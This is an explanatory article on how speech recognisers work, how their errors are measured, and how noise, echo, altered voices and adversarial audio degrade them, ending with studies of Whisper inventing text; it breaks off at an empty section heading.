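# How speech recognition fails under noise, altered voices and deliberate attack

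## How speech recognisers work and how their errors are measured

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is the conversion of recorded speech into text by a computer. The programs that do it, called speech recognisers, are used for voice assistants, live captions, dictation, some medical notes and some police reports. Their accuracy varies greatly with the recording. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, estimate that roughly the best systems of 2023 and 2024 got 1.4% of words wrong on clean English audiobooks, 11% in meetings and 25.5% at dinner parties with distant microphones. The audiobook figure makes recognisers look slightly better than they are, because the makers of LibriSpeech, the collection it comes from, ran an older recogniser over all the speakers and put the half it transcribed best into the "clean" part.

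### From microphone to encoder

Suppose someone takes two seconds to say "do not delete the file" to a laptop. The microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and the computer measures the voltage at regular intervals, with each measurement called a sample. Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, works with 16,000 samples a second, so the sentence becomes a list of 32,000 numbers.

Speech sounds differ in their mix of frequencies over a few hundredths of a second, so a single sample reveals almost nothing about which sound someone is making. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Whisper measures this mix. The program cuts the audio into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds (400 samples), starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and computes the energy in each of 80 frequency bands. The bands follow the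 mel scale, which, like human hearing, is finer at low pitches than at high ones. The program then takes the logarithm of each energy to produce a log-mel spectrogram, a grid of numbers with time along one side and pitch up the other. For the two-second sentence, the grid has about 200 columns of 80 numbers each.

A neural network called the encoder then turns this picture into a sequence of vectors, lists of numbers that each summarise the sound at one moment. Whisper's encoder halves the number of columns, which leaves one vector for every 20 milliseconds, or about 100 for the sentence. Each vector also depends on the surrounding sound, so a disturbance in one part of the recording can change the vectors for other parts.

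The encoder has produced about 100 vectors, but the sentence has only 22 characters, counting spaces, and nothing marks which vectors belong to which character. The recogniser's decoder solves this problem. Four decoder designs are common, and they differ in how much they rely on learned patterns of likely text.

### Four ways of producing the words

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is the simplest. For every vector, the network assigns a probability to each character and to an extra "blank" symbol. The program picks symbols, merges identical neighbours and throws the blanks away. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, illustrate this with the word "see". Ten frames that read s, blank, blank, e, e, blank, e, e, blank, blank collapse to s-e-e, and the blank in the middle is what preserves the double letter. Many other frame sequences collapse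 to the same word, so the probability of a text C given the audio X is a sum:

P(C | X) = Σ P(a₁ | h₁) · P(a₂ | h₂) · … · P(aₜ | hₜ)

The sum runs over every frame sequence a₁ … aₜ that collapses to C, and h₁ … hₜ are the encoder's vectors. Each factor depends only on the vector for its own frame, so once the encoder has finished, the letter at one frame has no influence on the letter at the next. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025) write in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* that, for this reason, CTC models do not inherently learn a language model. Engineers often add a separate one and score each candidate text by log P(text | audio) + α · log P(text), where the weight α sets how much the probability of the wording counts relative to the match with the audio.

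A transducer has such a component built in, a prediction network that runs alongside the encoder and takes as input the characters written so far. The program combines the outputs of the two and writes either a character or a blank, and a blank moves it on to the next vector. After "do not delet", an "e" is very likely even if a cough covers the end of the word. Since the decoder only moves forward through the audio, text can appear while the person is still talking, and output ends when the sound does. Transducers are therefore a common choice for live transcription.

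An attention decoder uses all of the encoder's vectors for each new piece of text, rather than moving through the audio frame by frame. It computes a weight for every vector, adds up the weighted vectors, and combines the result with the text produced so far. It stops when it produces a special end-of-sentence symbol. The length of the transcript is therefore a prediction, and nothing in the basic design forces the decoder to go through the audio in order, or only once. Prabhavalkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which attention models did very poorly on long or noisy utterances for this reason, while CTC did much better.

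Whisper is an attention model, and Radford and colleagues call its decoder an "audio-conditional language model". Early versions produced plausible but almost always wrong names for the people speaking, because many transcripts in the training data included names. Thirty seconds of audio rarely contains that information. A short round of extra training fixed this, but because the decoder is still a language model, it can also hallucinate, producing text that nothing in the audio supports.

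The fourth design replaces the decoder with a large language model (LLM), a network already trained on huge amounts of text. In *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (2026), a small connecting network converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can take as input, and engineers either leave the language model unchanged or adjust it lightly. The language model then continues from the audio much as it would from a written prompt. Papers differ in how they apply the LLM label. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) calls one of its variants "LLM-ASR" because the decoder has the same structure as a language model's. In *Open ASR Leaderboard*, Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) class that variant with ordinary transformer decoders and keep the LLM label for decoders that have been trained on large amounts of text and can work as text models on their own.

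Recognisers tend to do better on benchmarks when their decoders model which text is likely. Srivastav and colleagues compared 86 systems as of March 2026, and six of the ten best on short English recordings had LLM decoders. An attention model from Cohere came first, with an average error rate of 5.42%. The best CTC model came 34th, with 7.40%, but ran about five times as fast. Because these models differ in much besides their decoders, Omnilingual ASR allows a fairer comparison, offering the same kind of encoder with either CTC or a text-producing decoder. Across five European languages, the large CTC version had an average error rate of 5.84%, compared with 4.39% for the version with a text-producing decoder.

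### Word error rate

Those percentages are word error rates (WER). To compute one, a program lines up the transcript with a reference, the words the person actually said, using as few edits as possible. It counts the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I, and divides by the number of words in the reference, N:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

For the five-word sentence it works out like this:

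| Transcript | Edits | WER |
|---|---|---|
| do not delete the file | none | 0% |
| do delete the file | 1 deletion | 20% |
| do not delete a file | 1 substitution | 20% |
| the correct sentence, written three times over | 10 insertions | 200% |

A WER of 200% is possible because WER exceeds 100% whenever insertions outnumber the words recognised correctly. When de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, ran several models on artificially cleaned-up recordings, Whisper sometimes got stuck repeating the same text, and its worst result works out at a WER of 2,161%. A few such files can distort an average. When the researchers capped each file's error at 100%, the scores of one small Whisper model had a correlation of 0.99 with those of human listeners across test conditions. Without the cap, the correlation fell to 0.50. Another remedy is to add up the errors over all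 recordings and divide by the total number of words, which keeps a very short file from counting as much as a long one.

Formatting affects the measured error rate. If the reference has "10" and the recogniser writes "ten", a naive count includes this as an error. Researchers therefore normalise both texts first, removing punctuation and capitals and standardising numbers and spelling. Radford and colleagues saw WER drop by up to 50% on several datasets from normalisation alone, but they warn that their rules might favour Whisper because they developed them by looking at its output. When De Oliveira and colleagues left punctuation in, the measured accuracy of two CTC models that produce none fell by about ten percentage points, although the models recognised the spoken words no less accurately. WERs from two papers are hard to compare unless both used the same normalisation rules.

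None of this addresses the bigger problem that WER ignores how much an error changes the meaning. In the middle of the table, "Do delete the file" and "Do not delete a file" both score 20%, though the first may make someone lose their work and the second is only slightly odd English. *SITAR* (2026) proposes a measure of how far an error distorts the situation a sentence describes. In its similar examples, removing one "not" gives a WER of 0.0526, or one word in nineteen, whether this reverses someone's reason for choosing a flight or the choice itself. The proposed measure rates the reversed choice as worse, but only slightly (0.71 against 0.68), and the examples are hand-picked.

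*Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues, 2026) tested how often WER misleads in less contrived cases. In the study, 119 people read a correct transcript next to two machine transcripts and chose the better one. Where the readers agreed unanimously, the transcript they chose had the lower WER 75.47% of the time. Character error rate, the same calculation with letters in place of words, matched their choice 86.28% of the time, and the best of the more elaborate meaning-based measures did not beat it by a statistically significant margin. The material was read audiobooks and the readers never heard the audio, so the exact figures may not carry over to phone calls.

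Character error rate does not solve the problem in the example sentence either. Losing "not" and its space counts as four character errors out of 22, or 18%, and turning "the" into "a" counts as three, or 14%. The first error correctly scores worse, but only because it changes more characters. If negations matter, their errors need to be counted separately. *Beyond WER* (2026), which covers software that writes up medical consultations, uses a negation error rate, the share of dialogues in which at least one clinically relevant item flips, such as "no fever" becoming "fever".

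### Signal-to-noise ratio

Tests with added sound also need a measure of how much was added. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the energy of the speech with the energy of everything else, on a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(speech energy / noise energy)

At 0 dB, speech and noise have equal energy. At 10 dB the noise has a tenth of the speech's energy, at 20 dB a hundredth, and at 27 dB about one five-hundredth. At negative values the noise is stronger, with nearly 1.8 times the speech's energy at −2.5 dB.

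De Oliveira and colleagues asked 20 people to transcribe clean recordings and recordings with noise between −2.5 and 10 dB. The listeners got 95.1% of the words right on clean speech and 85.6% in noise. QuartzNet, a small CTC recogniser, got 94.6% on clean speech but 58.2% in noise. Parakeet, a transducer from NVIDIA, went from 97.0% to 95.0%, well above the listeners' score in noise. Besides being a transducer, Parakeet is about thirty times larger than QuartzNet and was trained on some 120,000 hours of speech. The researchers point to both its modelling of likely text and its large-scale, noisy training data, but their experiment cannot separate the two effects.

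SNR is normally an average over the whole recording, so a door that slams during the word "not" can make the most important word inaudible and still leave the SNR high. SNR also measures only how strong a sound is, regardless of its shape.

### Noise, altered voices and deliberate attacks

Attacks differ from accidental noise in the shape of the added sound. Traffic, echo, a cheap microphone or a bad phone line degrade speech in the same way whichever recogniser receives it. In security research, a perturbation is a change to the audio that someone has computed to alter a recogniser's output. Even a very quiet perturbation can cause serious errors, so a system that copes well with café noise at 10 dB may still fail on a computed sound at 27 dB.

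An altered voice can cause errors even when no other sound is added. The speaker may be a child, be ill or speak a dialect that was rare in the training data, or software may have processed, synthesised or cloned the voice. Jurafsky and Martin give an error rate of 16.2% for interviews with speakers of African American English, against 11% for phone calls between family members. The two figures come from different conversations and recordings, so dialect may not account for the whole gap.

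Transcription is a different task from speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to the person it is supposed to belong to. A bank that lets customers log in by voice uses verification, and a good verification system should reach the same result regardless of the words spoken. A good recogniser should write the same words whoever says them, so it may easily transcribe a cloned voice that fools the bank.

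Deliberate attacks have a vocabulary of their own. An adversarial example is audio with a perturbation that people hear as normal, or at least as harmless, and that the recogniser gets wrong. Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*, call an attack untargeted if any wrong transcript will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. Turning "do not delete the file" into gibberish would be untargeted; turning it into "delete every file" would be targeted, and is harder. Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack they have the model's internals and can calculate how each small change in the sound shifts the output. In a black-box attack they can only submit audio and look at what comes back. One way around that limit is to compute the perturbation on a model they do have and hope that it also works on the other, which researchers call transfer. A universal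 perturbation is a single sound that works on many utterances, including ones the attacker has never heard. (Some papers say that it "transfers" between utterances, but the word more often refers to models.)

An attacker may feed the perturbation in as a file or play it over the air, from a loudspeaker to a microphone. According to Liu and colleagues, when it is played over the air, the room adds echo, the equipment filters some frequencies, and background noise covers others. Most perturbations added to speech must also line up with it in time, but the attacker does not know when a live speaker will say the next word.

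## Controlled tests with noise, echo and damaged recordings

In a controlled test, a recogniser transcribes the same recording twice, once clean and once after a researcher has damaged it in a known way. The words and the voice stay the same, so any extra errors come from the damage. Errors in a recording from a real café are harder to trace to one cause, because the room, the microphone and the way people talk all change together.

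### How the tests are built

Noise is the simplest damage to add. Patel, Behera and Sharma (2026), in *NOPE-HYPE*, give the formula for mixing speech s with noise x at a chosen SNR:

y(t) = s(t) + g · x(t), where g = RMS(s) / RMS(x) · 10^(−SNR/20)

RMS, the root mean square, measures the average strength of a recording. If speech and noise start out equally strong and the target is 10 dB, g is 0.32. This reduces the noise to 32% of its original amplitude and a tenth of the speech's energy.

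Simulating a room takes more work. When someone claps, the sound reaches a microphone directly and then again as hundreds of weaker copies reflected from the walls. The pattern of these copies is the room's impulse response, h. To place a clean recording in that room, a program adds up one delayed and weakened copy of the speech for each reflection:

y(t) = Σ h(k) · s(t − k)

Researchers either measure the room's impulse response, h, in a real room or calculate it by treating the walls as mirrors for sound. They usually describe the strength of the echo by RT60, the time the sound takes to fall by 60 dB after its source stops. Unlike traffic noise, echo makes the end of each vowel run into the next consonant.

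To imitate a telephone line, a program reduces the recording to 8,000 samples a second, which removes everything above 4,000 Hz, and then applies the compression that phone networks use. Clipping flattens the peaks of the sound wave when someone speaks too loudly for the equipment. A program imitates it by cutting off every value above a ceiling.

The Aurora tests, which began around 2000, mixed noise with simple speech such as strings of digits. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) considers the Aurora material too easy for modern recognisers. The CHiME challenges instead recorded speech in everyday places. For CHiME-4 (2016), people read sentences aloud in places such as buses and cafés. CHiME-6 (2020) used real dinner parties, with some microphones on the guests and others across the room.

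People raise their voices and speak differently in loud places, and simulations that add noise to a recording afterwards cannot reproduce this. CHiME-4 allows a rough check because it contains both real and simulated noisy recordings. In *Mega-ASR*, Xie, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran eleven existing systems on both parts, and ten made more errors on the simulated one. Whisper Large v3 had a WER of 5.65% on the real recordings and 8.39% on the simulated ones. Simulated noise is therefore not always the easier test, although the two parts may also differ in ways other than the source of the noise.

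### Speech Robust Bench

Developers used to choose their own noise tests, which made their results hard to compare. Shah and colleagues put 114 test scenarios into one benchmark. They took clean audiobooks and TED talks and added recorded noise, music, other voices, echo, filters and changes of speed and pitch, most of them at four strengths. They also included recordings of real meetings and the CHiME-6 dinner parties, accented speech, synthetic speech and computed attacks.

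Their main measure is the WER on damaged speech minus the WER on clean speech. Before averaging, they divide this by an estimate of how much the damage lowers the sound quality, so that errors on slightly damaged recordings count for more. The results, apart from the clean WER, are therefore scores and not percentage points. Lower is better:

| Model | Clean WER | Everyday noise | Rooms and echo | Special effects | Average of nine categories |
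|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 8.0% | 3.1 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 |
| Parakeet (transducer) | 5.9% | 4.2 | 11.8 | 6.4 | 15.0 |
| Whisper medium | 7.9% | 2.8 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 15.4 |
| Parakeet (CTC) | 6.0% | 4.2 | 13.5 | 9.6 | 15.9 |
| Canary | 6.0% | 4.4 | 15.3 | 15.0 | 17.5 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 19.0 | 37.3 | 24.1 | 42.4 |

Canary, a recogniser from NVIDIA, was first on the Open ASR Leaderboard at the time, and Whisper large was tenth. In these tests, Whisper came first and Canary fifth. Canary handled added noise about as well as the others, but it was much more sensitive to echo, real rooms and changes in speed and pitch. It still comes fifth when the average leaves out special effects, which arguably should count less than noise because few people need a transcript of speech at double speed.

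Subtracting the clean WER favours models that start with a higher one. Whisper large's clean WER was two points higher than Canary's, so its small increase in everyday noise does not mean its transcripts had fewer errors than Canary's. For rooms and echo, the difference in scores is too large for the gap in clean WER to explain much of it.

These models are from 2024 or earlier, so their ranking is out of date, but Wav2Vec 2.0 still shows that a model can be weak despite being trained on 60,000 hours of speech. Across all the models, Shah and colleagues found that larger ones tended to be more robust, while the amount of training data made little difference.

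### WildASR

Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, tested seven newer or still widely used systems with a benchmark called WildASR, which covers English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Separate parts deal with the speaker (children, older people, accents) and with difficult content such as very short or cut-off sentences. For the part on recording conditions, the researchers took both read sentences and real conversations and damaged each recording in five ways:

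- They simulated echo with an RT60 of 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 seconds.
- They kept the room the same and moved the simulated microphone 4, 8 or 16 metres away.
- They passed the speech through a mobile (GSM) or landline (G.711) phone codec.
- They clipped the loudest 40% of amplitude values.
- They inserted three or five bursts of steady noise, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, between stretches of speech.

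On clean read speech, the average error rate over all systems and languages was 5.7%. (For the three Asian languages this is a character error rate.) The English averages were as follows:

| Condition | Read speech | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Echo | 9.5% | 31.9% |
| Distant microphone | 15.8% | 26.0% |
| Landline codec | 10.4% | 20.5% |
| Mobile codec | 5.2% | 22.9% |
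| Clipping | 15.6% | 30.6% |
| Noise gaps | 6.7% | 87.6% |

The last row is the most surprising. The bursts total at most two seconds of noise and fall between stretches of speech, so they cover none of the words. They raised the error rate by 2.5 points on read English and by 67.7 points on English conversation. The error rate reached 138.7% in Japanese conversation and 140.5% in Korean, which is only possible if the systems wrote a great deal that nobody had said. In Chinese conversation it was 24.9%.

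Tay and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate rose from 3.8% on clean read speech to 61.2% on conversation with noise gaps. The noise does not account for the whole increase, because the type of speech also changed. When the researchers added the same gaps to read speech, Gemini's error rate averaged about 6.5% over the four languages, so the gaps are clearly much more harmful in conversation.

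The averages also hide large differences between systems. The landline codec raised the average error rate on read English from 4.1% to 10.4%, but nearly all of the increase came from Qwen2-Audio, whose error rate rose from 5.8% to 48.3%. The other six systems' error rates rose by about 0.3 points on average. Similarly, most of the increase from a distant microphone came from Nova 2, a commercial product from Deepgram, whose error rate rose from 6.0% to 71.0%. The average for the other six rose from 3.8% to 6.6%.

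The landline codec barely affected Nova 2, and the distant microphone had little effect on Qwen2-Audio, at least in English. Robustness to one kind of damage is therefore a poor predictor of robustness to another, so someone who wants to use a recogniser over the phone needs that product's results on phone audio.

### Why the worst tenth fails first

A system can also become unreliable for some users while its average error rate still looks stable. Tay and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio on read speech with gradually increasing echo. They recorded the overall WER and the 90th percentile (P90), the error rate that only the worst tenth of utterances exceed. The overall WER rose slowly, while the P90 rose much faster.

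Suppose, for example, that a system transcribes 100 utterances of equal length, each with a WER of 4%. If stronger echo raises the WER of 15 utterances to 60% and leaves the other 85 unchanged, the average rises to only 12.4%, but the P90 rises to 60%.

Utterances fail at different levels of degradation because some are clearer to begin with. Slow, loud speech can lose a lot of detail and remain clear, unlike a short, mumbled sentence. The failure can also be abrupt. Xie and colleagues observed that when the WER is below about 30%, most errors are confusions between single words. Above that level, recognisers start to drop or invent whole sentences. Near this threshold, a little more echo can therefore turn a transcript with a few wrong words into a useless one.

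Tay and colleagues propose that a product should stop transcribing beyond the point where the P90 begins to rise steeply. They show this pattern only for echo and on one system, so the limit would need to be measured again for other products and other kinds of damage.

### Comparison with human listeners

Researchers at Baidu and Microsoft claimed in 2016 and 2017 that their recognisers had reached human parity on some tests. Any remaining human advantage may show up in noise. Human annotators of WildASR samples had an average error rate of 4.7%, far below the machine error rate of 87.6% for English conversation with noise gaps, and Tay and colleagues conclude that the speech is still largely intelligible to people. But the human figure covers the whole benchmark, including children's speech and cut-off sentences. There is no separate figure for noise or echo, so it does not measure how large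 the human advantage is in any one condition.

The listening experiment by de Oliveira and colleagues compares listeners and recognisers more directly, and its result is quite different. In noise, Parakeet made about a third as many errors as the listeners, though the much smaller QuartzNet made nearly three times as many. Good recognisers can therefore beat ordinary listeners when the only problem is added noise.

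Both results can be true because they concern different failures. Noise over speech hides information from both people and machines, and a recogniser with a strong model of likely text can fill in many of the missing words. A short burst of noise between two phrases hides no words, and people easily ignore it, but some recognisers then fail to transcribe the rest of the sentence correctly or begin to output words that nobody said.

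Some of the errors in conversation may also come from disagreements about what a correct transcript is. Tay and colleagues acknowledge that conventions for transcribing "um" and half-finished words vary by language and use. A recogniser that leaves them out will get a worse score if the reference includes them, even if no user would mind.

### What noise does to a task

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) used simulated customer service calls to test whether voice agents complete tasks correctly, which an error rate does not measure. A language model played the caller through a synthetic voice, and agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI had to do things like exchange an order or correct an address. These agents process sound directly instead of producing a transcript first. The researchers counted a task as completed if the shop's database ended up in the right state and the agent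 had given the caller the required information.

On average, the agents completed 55% of the 114 retail tasks over a clean phone line and 51% with noise. The noise included background sound, sudden bursts such as a barking dog, muffled speech and the loss of about 2% of the audio. Google's agent fell from 45% to 40%, OpenAI's from 71% to 67% and xAI's from 48% to 46%.

A four-point difference is only four or five tasks per agent. It could partly be chance, since xAI's score rose by four points when the researchers added interruptions, which should not help much. Accents alone lowered the average by ten points, and noise, accents and interruptions together lowered it by 17. The researchers report that this combined drop was statistically significant for every agent.

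A small average loss can still be serious for the calls it affects. The most common obstacle was identifying the customer. Agents misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and without a match they could do nothing else. Surnames and order numbers have little of the redundancy that lets a system guess a missing word in an ordinary sentence.

Transcription errors explain only some of the agents' failures. Ray and colleagues examined 48 failed calls on tasks that most agents could complete under clean conditions but not under realistic ones. The agent's transcription errors caused 16 of the failures, and its faulty reasoning caused another 16. GPT-5, working from text, completed 81% of the retail tasks, so most of the gap between voice and text is present even without added noise.

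### Training on damaged speech

The most direct remedy is to train models on damaged recordings, but the choice of damage matters. Patel and colleagues trained two medium-sized models, Whisper and SeamlessM4T, on 50 hours of English speech under several noise conditions. The models translated the speech into Hindi, so the error rates are for the translated text and are much higher than for transcription.

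Whisper had an error rate of 57.2% when trained only on clean data. Training with real noise from 12 environments lowered the rate to 55.6%, and training with simulated noise that matched those environments lowered it to 55.5%. Training with Gaussian noise, a plain hiss that is easy to generate, raised it to 62.7%. The order was the same for SeamlessM4T, but the differences were smaller.

The gains from realistic noise are modest. In another experiment from the paper, repeating the training with different random seeds gave standard deviations of 0.8 to 2.6 points, so an improvement of one or two points may be chance. The harm that Gaussian noise did to Whisper is less likely to be chance. Adding simulated room echo also raised SeamlessM4T's error rate, from 45.9% to 48.0% on noisy speech and from 43.7% to 45.4% on clean speech. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the simulated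 rooms and the test recordings.

Mega-ASR applies the same idea on a much larger scale. Xie and colleagues generated 2.4 million damaged clips from clean speech, using seven effects and 54 plausible combinations of them, such as distance plus echo to simulate a church. They discarded clips with a WER above 70%, because these made training unstable. They then trained Qwen3-ASR, an existing recogniser, on progressively harder clips.

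In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model produced several transcripts for each clip and received a score for each. WER alone is a poor score on very hard clips, because almost every attempt is bad and the differences carry little information, so the researchers added two other scores. One gives partial credit for nearly correct words, and the other rewards a transcript of about the right length with the main words in order. The first counts for more when the WER is below 30%, and the second when it is above.

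The average WER on three noisy test collections fell from 7.93% to 6.70%. Most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. On VOiCES, a collection of speech that researchers replayed and recorded in real rooms, the WER went from 8.94% to 7.59% after the first stage and to 7.35% at the end. NOIZEUS, an older collection of about a thousand noisy clips, shows how the benefit depends on the SNR:

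| System | 0 dB | 5 dB | 10 dB | 15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 62.40% | 20.56% | 6.15% | 2.64% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 34.71% | 12.55% | 3.93% | 2.17% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 23.97% | 8.47% | 3.41% | 1.96% |
| Mega-ASR | 19.80% | 6.61% | 2.79% | 0.88% |

Mega-ASR still gets about one word in five wrong when speech and noise are equally strong. It also lost some accuracy on clean speech, where its error rate rose from 6.25% to 7.44% on European Parliament speeches and from 3.93% to 5.43% on one Chinese collection. Adding a small classifier that sends clean recordings to the original model brought these rates back to 6.26% and 3.86%, while the average on the noisy collections rose only to 6.76%.

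### Microphone arrays and speech enhancement

Another approach is to improve the sound before it reaches the recogniser. A voice reaches the microphones of an array at slightly different times. A program can shift the recordings until the speech lines up and then add them. With M microphones, the amplitude of the speech grows M times and its energy M² times. If the noise at each microphone is independent, its energy grows only M times. The SNR therefore improves by up to 10 · log₁₀(M), or 7.8 dB for six microphones.

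The gain is smaller in real rooms, because neighbouring microphones pick up much of the same noise and echo arrives from many directions. Even so, a few decibels can greatly reduce errors. In the NOIZEUS results, Whisper's error rate falls from 34.71% at 0 dB to 12.55% at 5 dB.

Speech enhancement software tries to estimate the clean speech in a recording from a single microphone. The result often sounds better to people but can be harder for a recogniser to transcribe. The software may remove faint consonants along with the noise, or leave distortions that were absent from the recogniser's training data. The endlessly repeating transcripts that de Oliveira and colleagues got from Whisper came from recordings cleaned this way. Enhancement is more likely to help a recogniser whose training data contained little noise. For a model that already handles noise well, the distortions can cause more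 errors than the cleaning prevents, so the only safe check is to compare its error rates with and without the software.

### Have models learned the benchmarks?

Most test collections are public, including LibriSpeech and FLEURS (the source of WildASR's read sentences). A model might have a low error rate on them because it was trained on the recordings, or because its developers kept adjusting it until it did well on that type of audio. If so, its error rate on clean audio is misleadingly low, and part of the apparent damage from noise is the loss of this advantage.

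Good evidence supports the milder version of this suspicion. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a Wav2Vec 2.0 model trained on LibriSpeech's training recordings. The two had almost the same error rate on LibriSpeech's test recordings, but Whisper made about 55% fewer errors on average across other collections. Much of the Wav2Vec model's skill with audiobooks did not carry over to other recordings, which can happen even if no test recordings leaked into the training data.

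Noise benchmarks have the same problem. Xie and colleagues used the 0 dB part of NOIZEUS to compare several ways of distributing difficulty across their training clips, then reported Mega-ASR's results on the same collection. Its WER fell by about a fifth on NOIZEUS but only from 5.39% to 5.23% on CHiME-4. Its improvement on VOiCES suggests that it learned something more general, but the NOIZEUS figure is probably slightly inflated. Mega-ASR's training also used noise from MUSAN and ESC-50, which Speech Robust Bench draws on, so a good result on that benchmark would be less impressive for a model trained this way.

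New recordings are a better test. Xie and colleagues collected 1,500 real clips in English and Mandarin from the internet and 16 volunteers. Gemini 3 Flash had been the worst of the eleven existing systems on NOIZEUS, with an average WER of 26.82%. On the new clips with real noise, its error rate was 7.63%, close to the 7.51% of Qwen3-ASR, the best existing system. Whisper, whose error rate on NOIZEUS had been about half of Gemini's, was now at 16.57%. Earlier exposure to NOIZEUS could explain part of this reversal, but so could the addition of Mandarin or milder noise, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

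## Tests in which recognisers write words nobody said

Some recognisers return a sentence for a recording of silence, when they should return an empty transcript. Unlike a misheard word, a hallucination corresponds to no sound in the recording, and it can read smoothly enough that someone reading only the transcript would have no reason to doubt it.

### How a decoder fills a gap

An attention decoder builds up the probability of a transcript one piece at a time:

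P(y₁ … yₙ | X) = P(y₁ | X) · P(y₂ | y₁, X) · … · P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, X)

Here X is the encoder's output and y₁ … yₙ are the pieces of text, ending with the end symbol. Each factor depends on both the sound and the words already written. When someone speaks clearly, the sound determines most of the choices, but when X comes from silence or a running engine, it makes no particular word more likely, and the choice depends mostly on which text was common in training.

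Whisper's training text came from the internet, and nobody checked it by hand. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that such data may pair silence, noise or music with arbitrary text, which teaches the model a false connection between them. A video might end with music and the subtitle "Thank you for watching". Once the decoder has written "Thank", it is very likely to write "you" and then the rest of the phrase. Loops can arise in a similar way, because after two copies of a phrase, a third is likely.

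Recognisers may also add words when speech is cut off. Training recordings mostly contain complete sentences, so if the connection drops just after a caller says "delete", the decoder may add a likely next word before it stops. Tay and colleagues warn that this matters for software that acts on the transcript, because "delete" and "delete all" are very different commands.

To filter out invented text, Whisper discards a segment's text if the estimated probability that the segment contains no speech is above 0.6 and the text's average log-probability is below −1 (roughly a 37% probability for each word or word fragment). Aparin and colleagues found that hallucinations often pass this filter because the model gives the text a high probability and the absence of speech a low one. A stock phrase like "thank you" is easy to predict, so a high probability is poor evidence that anyone said it.

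### Why the error rate hides the harm

A recogniser that turns "delete" into "delete all" has inserted one word. The WER for that recording is 100%, but in a test with 10,000 words the error adds only 0.01 percentage points. Whole invented sentences can also have little effect on the average. If a recogniser transcribes 1,000 recordings of 15 words each and adds ten invented words to 14 of them, its WER rises by about 0.9 points. Another recogniser that invents no words but mishears slightly more of the spoken ones could have the same WER.

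*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a misheard phrase, "orchestra violence", which a reader can easily recognise as "orchestra violins". An invented sentence contains no such clue, so a reader may attribute it to the speaker.

### Whisper and speakers with aphasia

In the best-known test of this problem, Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 audio segments through Whisper in April and May 2023. The segments, each about a sentence long, came from nearly 40 hours of interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group.

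The words Whisper invented often changed from one run to the next, so the researchers looked for segments where the transcripts from two runs differed and were longer than what the person had said. They then checked these segments by hand. One person said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts got most of this right, but one added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl and the other added text about an egg wash.

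The researchers confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, since the method misses hallucinations that were identical in both runs. Of the 312 affected transcripts, 38% contained something harmful or misleading. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%. In one case, the recogniser added a "blood-soaked stroller" to a story about firefighters rescuing a cat. Made-up names, relationships or illnesses appeared in 13%, and a made-up illness in a medical note could mislead a doctor. False authority, such as thanking viewers or referring them to a website, appeared in 8%.

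Hallucinations occurred in 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses were responsible, as they took up 41% of the recordings with aphasia and 15% of the others. Their regression supports this only in part. Its coefficients imply that a 26-point increase in the share of pauses, equal to the difference between the groups, raises the odds of a hallucination by about 28%, while ten extra words raise them by about 75%. After adjusting for pauses, aphasia was still associated with 44% higher odds, though this was not significant at the 5% level.

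By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still hallucinated on only 12 of the 187 segments, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI produced no hallucinations on the same segments, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had selected those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison could not show where the other services fail.

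### Recordings without speech

Hallucinations are easiest to count when nobody is speaking, because any text the recogniser writes is wrong. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) used recordings without speech to collect Whisper's most common hallucinations in a "bag of hallucinations". *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports that the earlier study found Whisper Large v3 produced text for 40.3% of non-speech inputs.

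How often a recogniser produces text from sounds without speech varies greatly with the sounds and the filter. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala got text from Large v3 for 44% of general environmental sounds and 76% of city sounds. A jackhammer was transcribed as "thank you" and a car horn as "the train is coming up". Aparin and colleagues report 96% for the same model on the same collection of city sounds. The difference is probably largely due to the filter. Aparin and colleagues kept text with a high confidence score even if the model's estimated probability of speech was low, while Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala discarded it.

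A larger model is not necessarily less likely to invent text. The small version of Whisper produced text for only 12% of the city sounds in Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's test. The problem may also spread to other recognisers. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers trained Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper on Whisper's transcripts, so these models may have learned from its invented text.

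### Earnings calls and human labels

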